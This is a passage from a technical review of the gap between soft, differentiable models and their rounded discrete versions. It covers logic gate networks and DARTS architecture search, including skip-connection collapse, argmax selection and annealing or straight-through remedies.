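which cannot exceed $1 - q_{g^*}$ in size. A neuron with 99% of its weight on one gate therefore shifts by at most 0.01, but such shifts can accumulate, as they do in Gerlach's hundred-gate network. In a group of 8,000 output neurons that are all 99% certain, they can add up to 80, although in practice many of them cancel.

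Kim attributes the selection gap to hedging. Gradient descent keeps a blended value that lowers the training loss, even if no single gate does well in that position. This is the same weakness the averaged objective has, repeated at thousands of neurons.

### Sixteen weights for four numbers

Argmax sometimes selects a gate other than the one a neuron most resembles, and hedging doesn't explain why. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* gives the example of a neuron with weights of 0.4 on "A", 0.3 on "B" and 0.3 on "A or B". The table shows how far that neuron is from each of the three gates.

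| Inputs (A, B) | Soft neuron | "A or B" | "A" | "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total distance from soft neuron | – | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Argmax picks "A" instead of the closer "A or B" because many different sets of weights describe the same soft neuron. The formulas for "A and B" and "A or B" add up to $ab + (a + b - ab) = a + b$, as do the formulas for "A" and "B". Moving 0.3 of weight from "A" to "A or B" and 0.3 from "B" to "A and B" therefore leaves the neuron's output unchanged for every input. The weights are then 0.1 on "A", 0.6 on "A or B" and 0.3 on "A and B", and argmax picks "A or B".

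Two neurons can behave identically in the soft network and still become different gates in the finished circuit. The training loss depends only on outputs, so it is the same for both. The gate a person reads can therefore depend on how gradient descent happened to distribute the weights, which the soft network's behavior does not determine.

Fojcik and colleagues show how large this freedom is. All 16 formulas are combinations of four terms, $1$, $a$, $b$ and $ab$, so four coefficients describe any mixture. In the example, they are 0, 0.7, 0.6 and −0.3. The 16 weights must sum to 1, so 15 can vary. Since only four numbers affect the output, there are 11 independent ways to change the weights without changing the neuron. They use the four coefficients to make training up to four times faster, but still round by taking the largest of the 16 weights, so the ambiguity remains.

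*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* removes it by training the four outputs directly, with one number between 0 and 1 for each combination of inputs:

$$g(a,b) = (1-a)(1-b)\,\omega_{00} + (1-a)\,b\,\omega_{01} + a\,(1-b)\,\omega_{10} + ab\,\omega_{11}$$

Rounding moves each $\omega$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The values 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1 become 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is the truth table of "A or B". No other gate is closer to the soft neuron on binary inputs, because rounding picks the closest bit for each of the four entries.

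The new parametrization, which uses four numbers per neuron instead of 16 weights, made a large difference in deep networks. One experiment used a convolutional network five times as deep as the original design on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. After rounding, the four-number version was more than 1.3 times as accurate as the 16-weight version. Before rounding, the two had differed by only a few percent, so most of the gap arose during rounding.

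But choosing the closest gate for each neuron does not always give the best circuit. In Gerlach's hundred-gate network, every neuron outputs 0.01 regardless of its inputs, so the closest gate is "always 0". Argmax selects the same gate, so the rounded network fails in the same way.

### Training time and depth

The gap between soft and rounded accuracy is usually largest early in training. Petersen and colleagues plotted both for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The two curves are clearly separated at first, when many neurons have not yet settled on a single gate, and nearly coincide late in training. All the accuracies they report, up to 86.29%, come from rounded networks.

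Kim found that the gap can be large early in training. With binary MNIST images and a softmax temperature of 2, the largest gap Kim recorded after the first fifth of training was 0.3 percentage points in networks with four layers, 1.6 with five and 24 with six. By the end, the gap was only 0.6 points even in the six-layer networks. On a binary version of CIFAR-10, the six-layer peak was 9 points, though those networks had less accuracy to lose. At a temperature of 1 or below, the gap on the binary digits never exceeded 0.2 points in the same period. Temperature has a strong effect because a gate whose score is 5 higher than the scores of the other 15 gates holds 91% of the weight at a temperature of 1 but only 45% at 2.

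Long training doesn't always remove the gap. *Mind the Gap* reports that after days or weeks of training on CIFAR-10, almost half of a network can remain unused, and attributes the gap to this unused part. Initialization may explain some of the disagreement. Petersen and colleagues start every neuron with about 90% of its weight on "pass on A", whereas the older random initialization spreads the weight across all 16 gates. Returning to random initialization lowered the accuracy of one of their rounded networks from 84.99% to 76.18%. It also made training much less stable, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of rounding alone.

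Depth makes rounding riskier because small uncertainties accumulate. A neuron with Petersen and colleagues' initial weights outputs about 0.95 if its first input is 1 and 0.05 if that input is 0. In a chain of such neurons, a 1 fades to about 0.68 after ten layers and 0.56 after twenty, while in the rounded circuit it stays exactly 1. Later layers of the soft network therefore receive values close to 0.5, which never occur in a Boolean circuit. Training normally sharpens the early layers first, which restores a clear signal to the later ones.

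A different initialization can keep the gap between the soft network and its Boolean circuit small. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* reports that when the four-number neurons all started out resembling AND or OR, the gap was small in networks of 4 or 20 layers but clear at 80 layers. With the pass-through initialization, it stayed small even at 80 layers.

### Constant gates

Constant gates are another reason deep circuits lose accuracy. In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026) trained both the gates and the wiring of networks that classify handwritten digits. In every layer except the last, "always 0" and "always 1" were the most common gates after training, however deep the network was. When they removed these two options from all layers but the last, the gap became much smaller and grew only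 slightly as they added layers, up to the maximum of ten. They kept constants in the last layer because they act as adjustable offsets to the class scores.

A constant gate can cause a gap between the soft network and the Boolean circuit. Suppose a neuron has weight 0.6 on "always 0" and 0.4 on "pass on A". Its soft output is 0.4 if A is 1 and 0 otherwise, so later layers can still recover A. Argmax keeps only "always 0", which removes that information. Choosing the gate closest to the soft output gives the same result, since 0.4 is closer to 0 than to 1. Someone reading the circuit would conclude that A is irrelevant at this point, although the soft network was using it.

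Mommen and colleagues report gaps whose size is hard to compare with Kim's. They subtract the rounded network's best test accuracy from the soft network's best, and the two can come from different points in training. They also used the argmax choices in every forward pass, so they did not minimize the soft network's loss.

The effect of depth also varied with the task. In deeper networks, the gap shrank slightly on Yin-Yang, an artificial dataset of points in a plane, but grew slightly or stayed the same on images of digits and clothing. The gap was smaller in networks with wider layers on all three datasets.

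An experiment by Mommen and colleagues suggests that redundant weights are not the only cause of the gap. They replaced the gates with lookup tables, which have no redundancy because they store one trainable number for each combination of inputs. With two inputs per table, accuracy after rounding held steady between three and six layers. With six inputs (64 numbers per table), accuracy was stable before rounding but fell with depth after rounding.

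### Are undecided gates the harmful ones?

It seems natural to expect the most damage from neurons that have not settled on a gate. Entropy measures how unsettled they are:

$$H = -\sum_g q_g \log_2 q_g$$

The entropy of a neuron's gate weights is 0 bits if one gate holds all the weight and 4 bits if all 16 share it equally. Gerlach tested entropy as a warning sign on two types of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. He fixed one neuron at a time to its highest-weighted gate, left the rest of the network soft, and measured the change in loss.

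He compared entropy with a score that estimates this change from the slope of the loss:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{arg}} - a)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $a$ is the neuron's soft output, and $a_{\text{arg}}$ is its output with the argmax gate. Suppose that on some image the output falls from 0.6 to 0, and the loss rises by 0.5 for each unit of output. The predicted change in loss for that image is −0.3, a small improvement. The score averages these predictions over many images. It takes little computation because ordinary training already calculates the slopes.

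The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the actual change in loss, averaged over five training runs. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the neurons in exactly the right order, and 0 means it is no better than chance.

| Convolutional layer | Compact-S: entropy | Compact-S: score | TreeLogicNet-S: entropy | TreeLogicNet-S: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
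| 2 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

Entropy is somewhat useful in the first layers and almost useless in the fourth, while the score does better in every layer of both networks. One reason is that entropy doesn't measure how much the competing gates' outputs differ. A neuron split evenly between "A" and "A or B" looks undecided, but if B is almost always 0, the two gates give nearly the same output and rounding is harmless. Entropy also doesn't reflect how strongly the rest of the network depends on the neuron. A circuit diagram that marked each gate with its final weight would therefore be a poor guide to where the circuit behaves differently from the soft network.

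The score works only for small changes. When Gerlach used it to choose among all 16 gates, rather than to judge the one argmax had chosen, the correlation was negative in six of the eight layers. Argmax typically moved a neuron's output by less than 0.002, while the gates with the best scores typically moved it by about 0.65, too far for a slope to be informative.

With shifts that small, fixing a typical neuron barely affects the network. A serious loss from rounding must come either from a minority of neurons that shift much more or from many tiny shifts that add up across the circuit. Gerlach's test fixes only one neuron at a time, so it cannot distinguish between these causes.

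## Why does differentiable architecture search collapse onto skip connections?

Argmax can also pick badly when each option is a whole neural network layer. Differentiable architecture search rounds only a few dozen mixtures, far fewer than a logic gate network does, so researchers could examine individual choices closely. Most of their results date from 2018 to 2021 and come from small image classifiers.

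### How DARTS searches

*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) cut the computation needed for architecture search to a few GPU days by relaxing the search. Earlier searches with comparable results took 2,000 GPU days with reinforcement learning or 3,150 with an evolutionary algorithm.

DARTS designs a cell, which is a small block of layers, and stacks copies of it to form a network. (It designs two kinds, one of which shrinks the image.) A cell has two inputs and four intermediate nodes. Each node has a connection from both inputs and from every earlier node, which makes 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 connections. Every connection has the same eight candidate operations:

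- four kinds of convolution, which apply trainable filters to the image
- two kinds of pooling, which take the maximum or the average over small neighborhoods
- a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged
- a zero operation, which outputs only zeros

The soft network, often called a supernet, runs all eight operations on every connection and averages their outputs, weighted by a softmax over trainable scores called α.

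The search has to train α together with the ordinary network weights $w$, such as the convolution filters. It uses separate data for each:

$$\min_\alpha\, L_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)$$

This is a two-level problem, because the best $w$ depends on α. Liu and colleagues give a small example with a training loss of $(w-\alpha)^2$ and a validation loss of $\alpha w - 2\alpha + 1$. Training moves $w$ to α, which turns the validation loss into $(\alpha-1)^2$, so the best α is 1. A method that treats $w$ as fixed gets a slope of $w - 2$ for α. At the solution, where $w = 1$, that slope is −1, so α moves away from it. DARTS instead applies one trial training step to $w$ before computing the slope. A step of size 0.5 takes $w$ to α, so the slope at the solution is zero.

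After the search, DARTS gives each connection its highest-weighted operation and keeps the two strongest connections into each node, which leaves eight of the 14 connections. It excludes the zero operation from this comparison, partly because a later normalization step cancels most of the effect of its weight. That weight is therefore almost arbitrary, like the redundant gate weights in a logic gate network. Liu and colleagues then discard all the trained filters, build a larger network from the chosen cells, and train it from scratch. Their best cell reached a test error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10.

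### Longer searches, worse networks

In DARTS, a longer search often produces a worse network. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *DARTS+*, trained the architectures that DARTS would have selected at different points in the search. As the search went on, the cells filled up with skip connections and the finished networks became less accurate. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small training photographs, the full search led to a test error of 46.1%, compared with 28.3% when the search stopped as soon as a cell contained two skip connections, at about the tenth pass through the data. PC-DARTS, a variant that seemed to avoid the problem, selected two skip connections after 200 passes and five after 600.

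*Fair DARTS* (Chu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) ran DARTS on the much larger ImageNet dataset to choose the operation in each of 19 layers. DARTS picked a skip connection for 11 of them, which amounts to deleting those layers, and the resulting network was 66.4% accurate. The paper's own method removed one layer and reached 75.6%.

The collapse does not show up in the soft network's validation error. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) built a search space with only 81 possible architectures and trained every one, making this one of the few cases where the discrete optimality gap can be measured exactly. DARTS came close to the best architecture, then moved to worse ones after about 40 passes, while the soft network's validation error stayed low. In another space, the options were a convolution and an operation that replaces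 its input with random noise. DARTS chose the noise for five of the eight connections in a cell.

### Why training favors skip connections

Chu and colleagues attribute the collapse to unfair competition between operations. A skip connection alongside a convolution forms a residual block, which outputs its input plus a correction. Deep networks made of such blocks are much easier to train than plain ones, so the skip connection's weight grows quickly. Because softmax weights must sum to 1, this growth reduces the convolution's weight. Argmax then keeps the skip connection and discards the convolution, even though the skip connection was useful because the two worked together.

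When Chu and colleagues removed skip connections from the candidates, no other operation dominated. The finished networks averaged 96.88% on CIFAR-10, against 96.76% for ordinary DARTS. Their *Fair DARTS* method gives each operation an independent weight between 0 and 1, so that one can grow without suppressing the others, and adds a term that pushes the weights toward 0 or 1. Its networks averaged 97.41%. Adding the same term to ordinary DARTS produced even more skip connections and left accuracy at 96.77%, so here too, more decisive weights did not lead to better choices.

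However, random cells with exactly two skip connections averaged 97.01% accuracy without any search, which is better than DARTS. Some of the gain from remedies that limit skip connections may therefore come from the limit itself.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search*, proved that skip connections speed up training. With fixed mixture weights, each training step multiplies the training loss by at most $1 - \eta\lambda/4$, where $\eta$ is the step size and

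$$\lambda \propto \sum_{s} \big(a^{\text{conv}}_{s}\big)^2 \prod_{t<s} \big(a^{\text{skip}}_{t,s}\big)^2$$

Here $a^{\text{conv}}_{s}$ is the weight of the convolution between node $s$ and the last node, and $a^{\text{skip}}_{t,s}$ is the weight of the skip connection from node $t$ to node $s$. For a node with two incoming connections, doubling both skip weights multiplies its term by 16, while doubling the convolution weight multiplies it by 4. Validation data come from the same distribution as training data, so Zhou and colleagues expect the validation loss to fall faster too, which would lead DARTS to raise the skip weights. In a test on CIFAR-10, networks with more of their convolutions replaced by skip connections trained faster.

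The theorem assumes very wide networks and a squared loss. The step from training loss to validation loss is also doubtful, because the soft networks that Liang and colleagues trained reached 99% accuracy on the training data but only 88% on validation data for CIFAR-10 and 60% for CIFAR-100.

Liang and colleagues consider this overfitting the main cause of the collapse. In their account, the early cells still extract features that work on new images, so the later cells do better on the validation data when they use skip connections to pass those features on. When they let cells at different depths have different designs, the first cells contained mostly convolutions and the last ones mostly skip connections. DARTS uses one design at every depth, so the skip connections that suit the last cells spread to the first.

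*DARTS-* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that ease of training matters. Chu, Wang and colleagues argue that a skip connection in the soft network both aids training and competes for a place in the final design, and that its weight reflects both roles. They added a separate skip connection to every mixture, with a weight that starts at 1 and falls to 0 by the end of the search. The added connection provides the training benefit, so the candidate's weight no longer has to. In one search space, the average test error fell from 4.58% to 2.65%, although the final step still selected operations by α.

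*Single-DARTS* (Hou, Jin and Chen, 2021) instead traces the collapse to the two-level setup. Early in the search, an untrained convolution mostly adds noise, so operations without trainable weights look better, and softmax then increases their advantage. Single-DARTS updates the filters and α on the same data, and its searches reached nearly the best architecture in a standard benchmark. But *DARTS-* also avoids the collapse while keeping both levels, so two-level optimization alone is not enough to cause it.

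### Sharp minima

Zela and colleagues proposed that the damage from rounding depends on how sharply the validation loss curves around the final α. If α is at a minimum of the loss, moving it by a distance $d$ raises the loss by at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max} d^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. Rounding moves α away from the minimum, so it should raise the loss more when $\lambda_{\max}$ is large.

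Zela and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Across 24 architectures in one search space, the eigenvalue and the final test error had a correlation of 0.867. They also measured the discretization gap by rounding the soft network while keeping its trained filters. Low curvature never came with a large drop in accuracy. When they stopped the search whenever the eigenvalue grew by more than a third within five passes through the data, the average test error on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.95% to 4.17% in the space with the noise operation.

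A better soft network can even lead to a worse final one. For depth estimation from two camera views, Zela and colleagues compared a search with undistorted training images to one with the strongest distortion they tried. With the distortion, the soft network's validation error rose from 4.49 to 7.45, but the final network's test error fell from 3.83 to 2.33.

The eigenvalue is an unreliable warning sign. In most *DARTS-* searches it kept growing, yet the final networks were good. A DARTS run and a *DARTS-* run in the same space ended with similar eigenvalues, 0.52 and 0.42, but their final accuracies were 94.84% and 97.58%. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) also found good architectures despite growing eigenvalues.

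One likely reason is that the formula holds only for small changes in α, and rounding changes α a lot. On one connection that *Fair DARTS* examined, the two largest weights were 0.176 and 0.174, so argmax discarded more than 80% of the mixture. Flatness over a wider range may still matter. When Chu and colleagues changed α in random directions, accuracy fell more gently in the *DARTS-* network than in the DARTS network. *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A$^2$M)* (2025) still uses flatness to improve architecture search.

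### A large weight on the weaker operation

These explanations mostly concern how the soft network trains. *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) instead questions the last step, which selects operations by argmax. This step assumes that a larger α marks a better operation, and the paper tests whether it does.

"Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS" measures an operation's strength by fixing one connection in a trained soft network to that operation, training the rest until it converges again, and recording the validation accuracy. On randomly chosen connections from several soft networks, the ranking by α often disagreed with the ranking by strength, and some operations with a small α were among the strongest.

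The next experiment used a search space with two candidates, a skip connection and a convolution. α was higher for the skip connection on 12 of the 14 connections, but the network performed better with the convolution on seven of the 14. At least five of the 12 skip connections were therefore the wrong choice.

Wang and colleagues also explain why skip connections get large weights even when nothing has gone wrong in training. Successive layers in a residual network refine the same set of features, so swapping two layers does limited harm. To see whether this holds for DARTS, they swapped connections within each cell of a trained soft network, and accuracy fell from 88.44% to 81.09%. Swapping layers lowered accuracy from 93.86% to 83.20% in a residual network and from 92.69% to 9.83% in VGG, a plain network without skip connections. The soft network behaves like the residual one, which suggests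 that all the connections in a cell estimate the same ideal features.

Call these ideal features $m^*$. The skip connection offers its input $x$ as an estimate of them, and the convolution offers its output $o(x)$. Let $V_s$ and $V_c$ be the variances of the errors $x - m^*$ and $o(x) - m^*$, and let $C$ be their covariance. The mixture has the smallest error variance when the skip connection's weight is

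$$\theta_{\text{skip}} = \frac{V_c - C}{V_s + V_c - 2C}$$

This is the usual rule for combining two noisy measurements, where the more precise one gets more weight. The input is usually the more precise estimate because it comes from an earlier mixture that already averages several estimates of $m^*$. With $V_s = 1$, $V_c = 4$ and $C = 0$, the skip connection gets a weight of 0.8. As training improves the earlier mixtures, $V_s$ falls, and at $V_s = 0.5$ the weight rises to 0.89. Wang and colleagues found that the lead of the skip connections grew as the soft network became more accurate, although both also grow with training time.

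In the same example, with weights of 0.8 on the skip connection and 0.2 on the convolution, the mixture's error variance is $0.64 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 4 = 0.8$, compared with 1 for the input. The whole improvement comes from the convolution, despite its smaller weight. If argmax keeps only the skip connection, that improvement is lost and the variance stays at 1. Later connections won't reduce it either if argmax reduces them to skip connections too.

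The derivation does not prove that the convolution is the better choice, though. Without further training, the convolution alone would have an error variance of 4. The evidence that it is often better comes from the experiment in which the rest of the network could adapt.

*Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) extends the derivation to three operations and concludes that the skip connection's score grows with the sum of the other two error variances. That formula is not exact because, if the errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variances. The skip connection still gets the largest of these weights whenever its error variance is smallest.

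### Choosing operations by removal

Measuring an operation's strength by retraining takes a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues use a faster test to build the final architecture. They pick a connection at random, remove each of its operations in turn, and measure the soft network's validation accuracy. They keep only the operation whose removal lowers accuracy most, then train the soft network for five more passes over the training data before moving to the next connection. A similar test decides which two connections each node keeps.

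With the same search procedure but a different selection rule, average test error on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.00% to 2.61%. Some of this came from the extra training between choices, since selecting by α with the same extra training gave 2.85%. The selection rule therefore contributed 0.24 of the 0.39 percentage points. The whole procedure took 0.8 days of computing instead of 0.4.

The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10 in four search spaces. For the last column, Wang and colleagues never trained α, so every operation had the same weight throughout the search. NAS-Bench-201 is a benchmark of 15,625 architectures with known accuracies, and the best has an error of 5.63%.

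| Search space | Selection by α | Selection by removal | Removal, α never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DARTS space | 3.00% | 2.61% | 2.87% |
| Convolution or skip connection | 4.85% | 2.79% | 2.59% |
| Convolution or noise | 7.20% | 2.64% | 2.58% |
| NAS-Bench-201 | 45.7% | 11.89% | 6.20% |

In three of the four spaces, selecting operations by removal worked better when α was never trained. In the space with the noise operation, selecting by removal gave convolutions on connections where selecting by α had given noise. The soft network therefore contained the information needed for a good choice, but the α weights did not reflect it.

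Wang and colleagues conclude that much of the collapse comes from selection rather than training. The success of *DARTS-*, which changes only the training and still selects by α, shows that training also contributes. These findings are compatible because training gives skip connections large weights for reasons unrelated to their value in the final network, and argmax selection then uses those weights as a measure of value. A remedy can change what the weights reflect or stop using them for selection.

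Newer work accepts this diagnosis but has not abandoned selection by weight. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still presents choosing the operation with the largest weight as the standard DARTS selection rule. In *MIDAS*, Subbotko (2026) lists "rank disorder", his term for the mismatch between weights and importance, among the major shortcomings of DARTS. His method computes new weights for every image, averages them over many images, and keeps the operations with the largest averages. It reached 97.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly the same as the 97.39% he reports for selection by removal.

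### Reading the weights of a mixture

A component's weight in a learned mixture shows how strongly the soft network uses it while all the others are present, so a large weight does not necessarily mean the component is important. It may have a large weight mainly because it makes training easier or passes on what earlier parts have already computed, while a component with a small weight may supply the only new information. Someone who read the α values in the noise experiment as measures of importance would conclude that random noise was the most useful operation on five of eight connections.

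This matters for any readable model whose author rounds a mixture with argmax or presents the weights as an explanation. Removing a component and measuring the effect tests its importance more directly than its weight does.

The comparison with interpretability is limited because DARTS retrains the architecture it selects. The published test errors are for a larger network with new filters, which nobody expects to give the same answers as the soft network. These errors therefore don't measure a discretization gap. Zela and colleagues did measure one, by recording the drop in accuracy with the trained filters in place. The DARTS experiments are good evidence that mixture weights can mislead, but they don't show how much behavior a readable model loses when its mixtures become single choices.

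## Do annealing and discrete forward passes close the gap?

Rounding changes a model's behavior because the soft model can blend options, while the hard model must choose one. Most remedies are meant to remove this blending before training ends. Annealing reduces it gradually, straight-through training computes every output with single choices, and freezing makes choices permanent partway through. Distillation instead trains a hard model to imitate the soft one. All of these can make the discretization gap small, and some remove it entirely, but the resulting hard model is not always better than one trained ordinarily and rounded at the end.

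### Lower temperatures

Annealing works well for weights that would otherwise still be spread out when training ends. In the six-layer networks that Kim trained on binary digits, the final gap was small at a temperature of 2 and zero, to one decimal place, at the four lower temperatures, which ranged from 0.05 to 1.

The cost is a weaker gradient. If a neuron's gates have outputs $g_j$ and weights $w_j$, and their mixture outputs $\bar h$, the slope of the loss with respect to the score $z_j$ is

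$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \frac{\delta}{\tau}\, w_j\,(g_j - \bar h)$$

where $\delta$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's output. Suppose a neuron chooses between a gate that outputs 0, with a score of 1, and a gate that outputs 1, with a score of 0. At $\tau = 1$, the second gate has a weight of 0.27 and its score has a slope of $0.20\,\delta$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the weight is about 0.00005 and the slope is about $0.0005\,\delta$, over 400 times smaller. Even if the second gate would be much better, training can hardly promote it anymore.

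Annealing starts at a high temperature, which gives every option a chance, but lowering the temperature then favors whichever option is ahead at the time. So it doesn't help when the wrong option is ahead, as skip connections often are in DARTS. A badly chosen temperature can also lower accuracy by far more than the gap itself. On a binary version of CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Kim's soft-trained networks ranged from 50.7% to 58.2% across the five temperatures.

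### Gumbel noise with single gates

*Mind the Gap* attributes the gap to neurons that never settle on a gate and to a loss that changes sharply around the trained weights. At each training step, its method adds fresh Gumbel noise to every neuron's 16 gate scores and uses only the gate with the highest noisy score, but takes the gradients from the Gumbel-softmax weights. The main experiment compares this method with ordinary soft training on CIFAR-10, in networks with 12 layers of 256,000 neurons and a limit of 48 GPU hours.

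Ordinary training produced a gap of about 3 percentage points. The new method reduced it by 98%, which would leave less than 0.1 points. The new method also reached the ordinary network's best rounded accuracy 4.5 times sooner, although each step took about 5% longer. In networks of 6 to 12 layers, the gap grew with depth under ordinary training but stayed small under the new method.

The comparison somewhat favors the new method. The ordinary network was still improving when its training time ran out, and it started from random gate scores rather than the pass-through initialization that Petersen and colleagues found works better. The size of the gap also depends on the data. With ordinary training, rounding lowered the accuracy of six-layer networks by 0.17 points on handwritten digits and 1.31 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 gap appeared only on new images, since the networks were 100% accurate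 on their training images both before and after rounding.

*Mind the Gap* also reports that 49.81% of gates were unused after ordinary training and none were unused after training with noise and single gates. The paper counts a neuron's gate as unused if the entropy of the neuron's gate weights is still in the range typical of untrained neurons. Such a neuron still outputs a blend of many gates, and rounding replaces that blend with one gate whose weight may be highest only by chance. If this happened to half the network and accuracy fell by only 3 points, the soft network probably depended little on most of these neurons.

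The method works over a wide range of temperatures. Final accuracy stayed between 56.3% and 57.5% at all seven settings from 0.05 to 1, but training was fastest near 0.25. The table shows some of the results.

| Temperature | Final accuracy | Training steps to come within 1% of the best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.6% | 972,000 |
| 0.05 | 56.4% | 602,000 |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 440,000 |
| 1 | 57.5% | 918,000 |
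| 2 | 48.0% | 1,342,000 |

The gap was small at every temperature, including 2, where the network was more than nine points less accurate than at 1.

### Does the noise help by flattening the loss?

*Mind the Gap* explains its results much as Zela and colleagues explained theirs for DARTS: rounding does less harm where the loss is flat. Let $f$ be the loss as a function of the scaled scores $z/\tau$. With noise in the scores, training minimizes the average of $f$ over a neighborhood, not its value at one point. Gumbel noise has a variance of $\pi^2/6$, and a second-order expansion gives

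$$J(z) \approx f(z/\tau) + \frac{\pi^2}{12\tau^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$, and its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, measures the total curvature. In one dimension at $\tau = 1$, a valley with curvature 1 incurs a penalty of 0.82, and a valley with curvature 10 incurs a penalty of 8.2. Training should therefore prefer the flatter valley.

The formula is unreliable at low temperatures, though. *Mind the Gap* predicts strong flattening at $\tau = 0.1$, but the formula omits terms that grow as $1/\tau^3$, which can be larger than the penalty at that temperature. The derivation also assumes a soft mixture in the forward pass, whereas the method uses single gates. At a temperature of 2, where the formula predicts almost no flattening, the gap was still small. The estimated curvature did fall with temperature, as predicted, but this flattening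 doesn't seem to be what closes the gap.

Kim tested the explanation by varying the noise and the forward pass separately. In six-layer networks at a temperature of 2, the largest gap during training was 24 points with soft mixtures and 40 with soft mixtures plus noise. With single gates, it was about 1 point with noise and zero without. Adding noise to soft mixtures increased the peak gap at all five temperatures. It also kept neurons from settling on one gate. At a temperature of 1, between 75% and 96% of the neurons in each layer had over 90% of their weight on one gate without noise, compared with 45% to 66% with it. Most of the effect on the gap had faded by the end of training, when the gap with noisy mixtures was 2.1 points at a temperature of 2 and below 1 point at the other four.

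*Mind the Gap* includes a similar test with a partly different result. Noise alone reduced the gap on CIFAR-10, and using single gates in the forward pass reduced it further but slightly slowed training. The two papers' results for noise alone differ, perhaps because the networks in *Mind the Gap* were twice as deep and had harder images to classify. In both papers, the gap shrank when the forward pass used single gates.

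When noise selects single gates in the forward pass, each training step measures the loss of one randomly drawn circuit, and the sampled objective is the average of these losses. The argmax circuit can still do worse than this average, as in the three-bit example, but the risk shrinks as the weights concentrate.

In Kim's version of this method, accuracy on binary digits after rounding fell from about 98% at temperatures of 0.5 and above to about 50% at 0.05. Kim attributes this to low temperatures concentrating the gradient on whichever gate the noise picked, so that an unlucky early pick reinforces itself. In *Mind the Gap*, the same kind of training reached 54.6% on CIFAR-10 at a temperature of 0.01, while Kim's networks fell to 18.9% on the binary version. Training time may account for much of the difference. The run in *Mind the Gap* needed almost a million steps to approach its best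 accuracy, while Kim stopped after 60,000, although with batches four times as large.

### Gradients that belong to a different function

Straight-through training addresses the mismatch between training and use most directly. An, Kim and colleagues point out in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) that, without noise, the circuit that runs during training is the one that remains afterward, so nothing is left to round. Mommen and colleagues apply the same approach to the wiring, so each gate input uses only its highest-weighted connection. The soft model is used only to compute gradients.

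The drawback is that the gradient combines two different models. In the formula for the slope, $\delta$ comes from the hard circuit's loss, while $w_j$ and $\bar h$ come from the soft mixture. *Differentiable Integer Programming is not Differentiable* (Sornwanee, 2026) examines a similar combination in a method for integer programs, which are problems of finding the best set of yes-or-no choices that satisfies some constraints. The method draws random choices to check whether a constraint fails, but takes the slope from softened versions of those choices.

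In his smallest example, a switch is on with probability $x$, and it outputs $x$ when on and 0 when off. The average output is $x^2$, which has a slope of $2x$. The slope computed separately for each random draw is 1 when the switch is on and 0 when it is off, which averages to $x$. At $x = 0.5$, this estimate is 0.5, but the true slope is 1. The estimate is too low because a larger $x$ also turns the switch on more often, and differentiating each draw separately leaves out the jump in output when the switch turns on.

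A wrong gradient can still lead to a good solution. In another of Sornwanee's examples, a single item weighs 1 and the limit is 0.95, so the only allowed choice is to leave the item out. The method's stated loss is lowest when the probability of including the item is about 0.67, so exact gradient descent on that loss would break the constraint most of the time. The method's incorrect gradient always pushes the probability toward 0, the right answer. Sornwanee suggests that this may be why the method performs well in practice.

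With two variables, the updates need not be the gradient of any loss. In a true gradient, the first slope changes with the second variable at the same rate as the second slope changes with the first. In Sornwanee's two-variable example, these rates differ almost everywhere. If the items weigh 2 and 1 and have equal probabilities, one rate is twice the other. These updates are therefore not the gradient of any continuous loss function of the usual kind, so the standard arguments that gradient descent settles at a minimum don't apply. Sornwanee does not analyze logic gates, but straight-through gates also combine hard values with soft slopes, and nothing guarantees that their updates lower the hard circuit's loss.

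Since the temperature doesn't affect which gate has the highest score, researchers can choose it purely to improve the gradients. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) uses a low temperature in the forward pass and a high one for the gradients, so that more gates receive a learning signal. On CIFAR-10, its trained networks used the 16 gate types more evenly than those from the comparison methods. Kim's method, CAGE, lowers the gradient temperature as neurons concentrate their weight on single gates, from 3 when all gates have equal weight to 0.5 when every neuron puts all its weight on one gate. The temperature is about 0.77 when the average top weight is 0.9. With CAGE, the noisy single-gate networks no longer collapsed, and their accuracy on binary CIFAR-10 was at least 58.0% in every setting.

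### Depth without a gap

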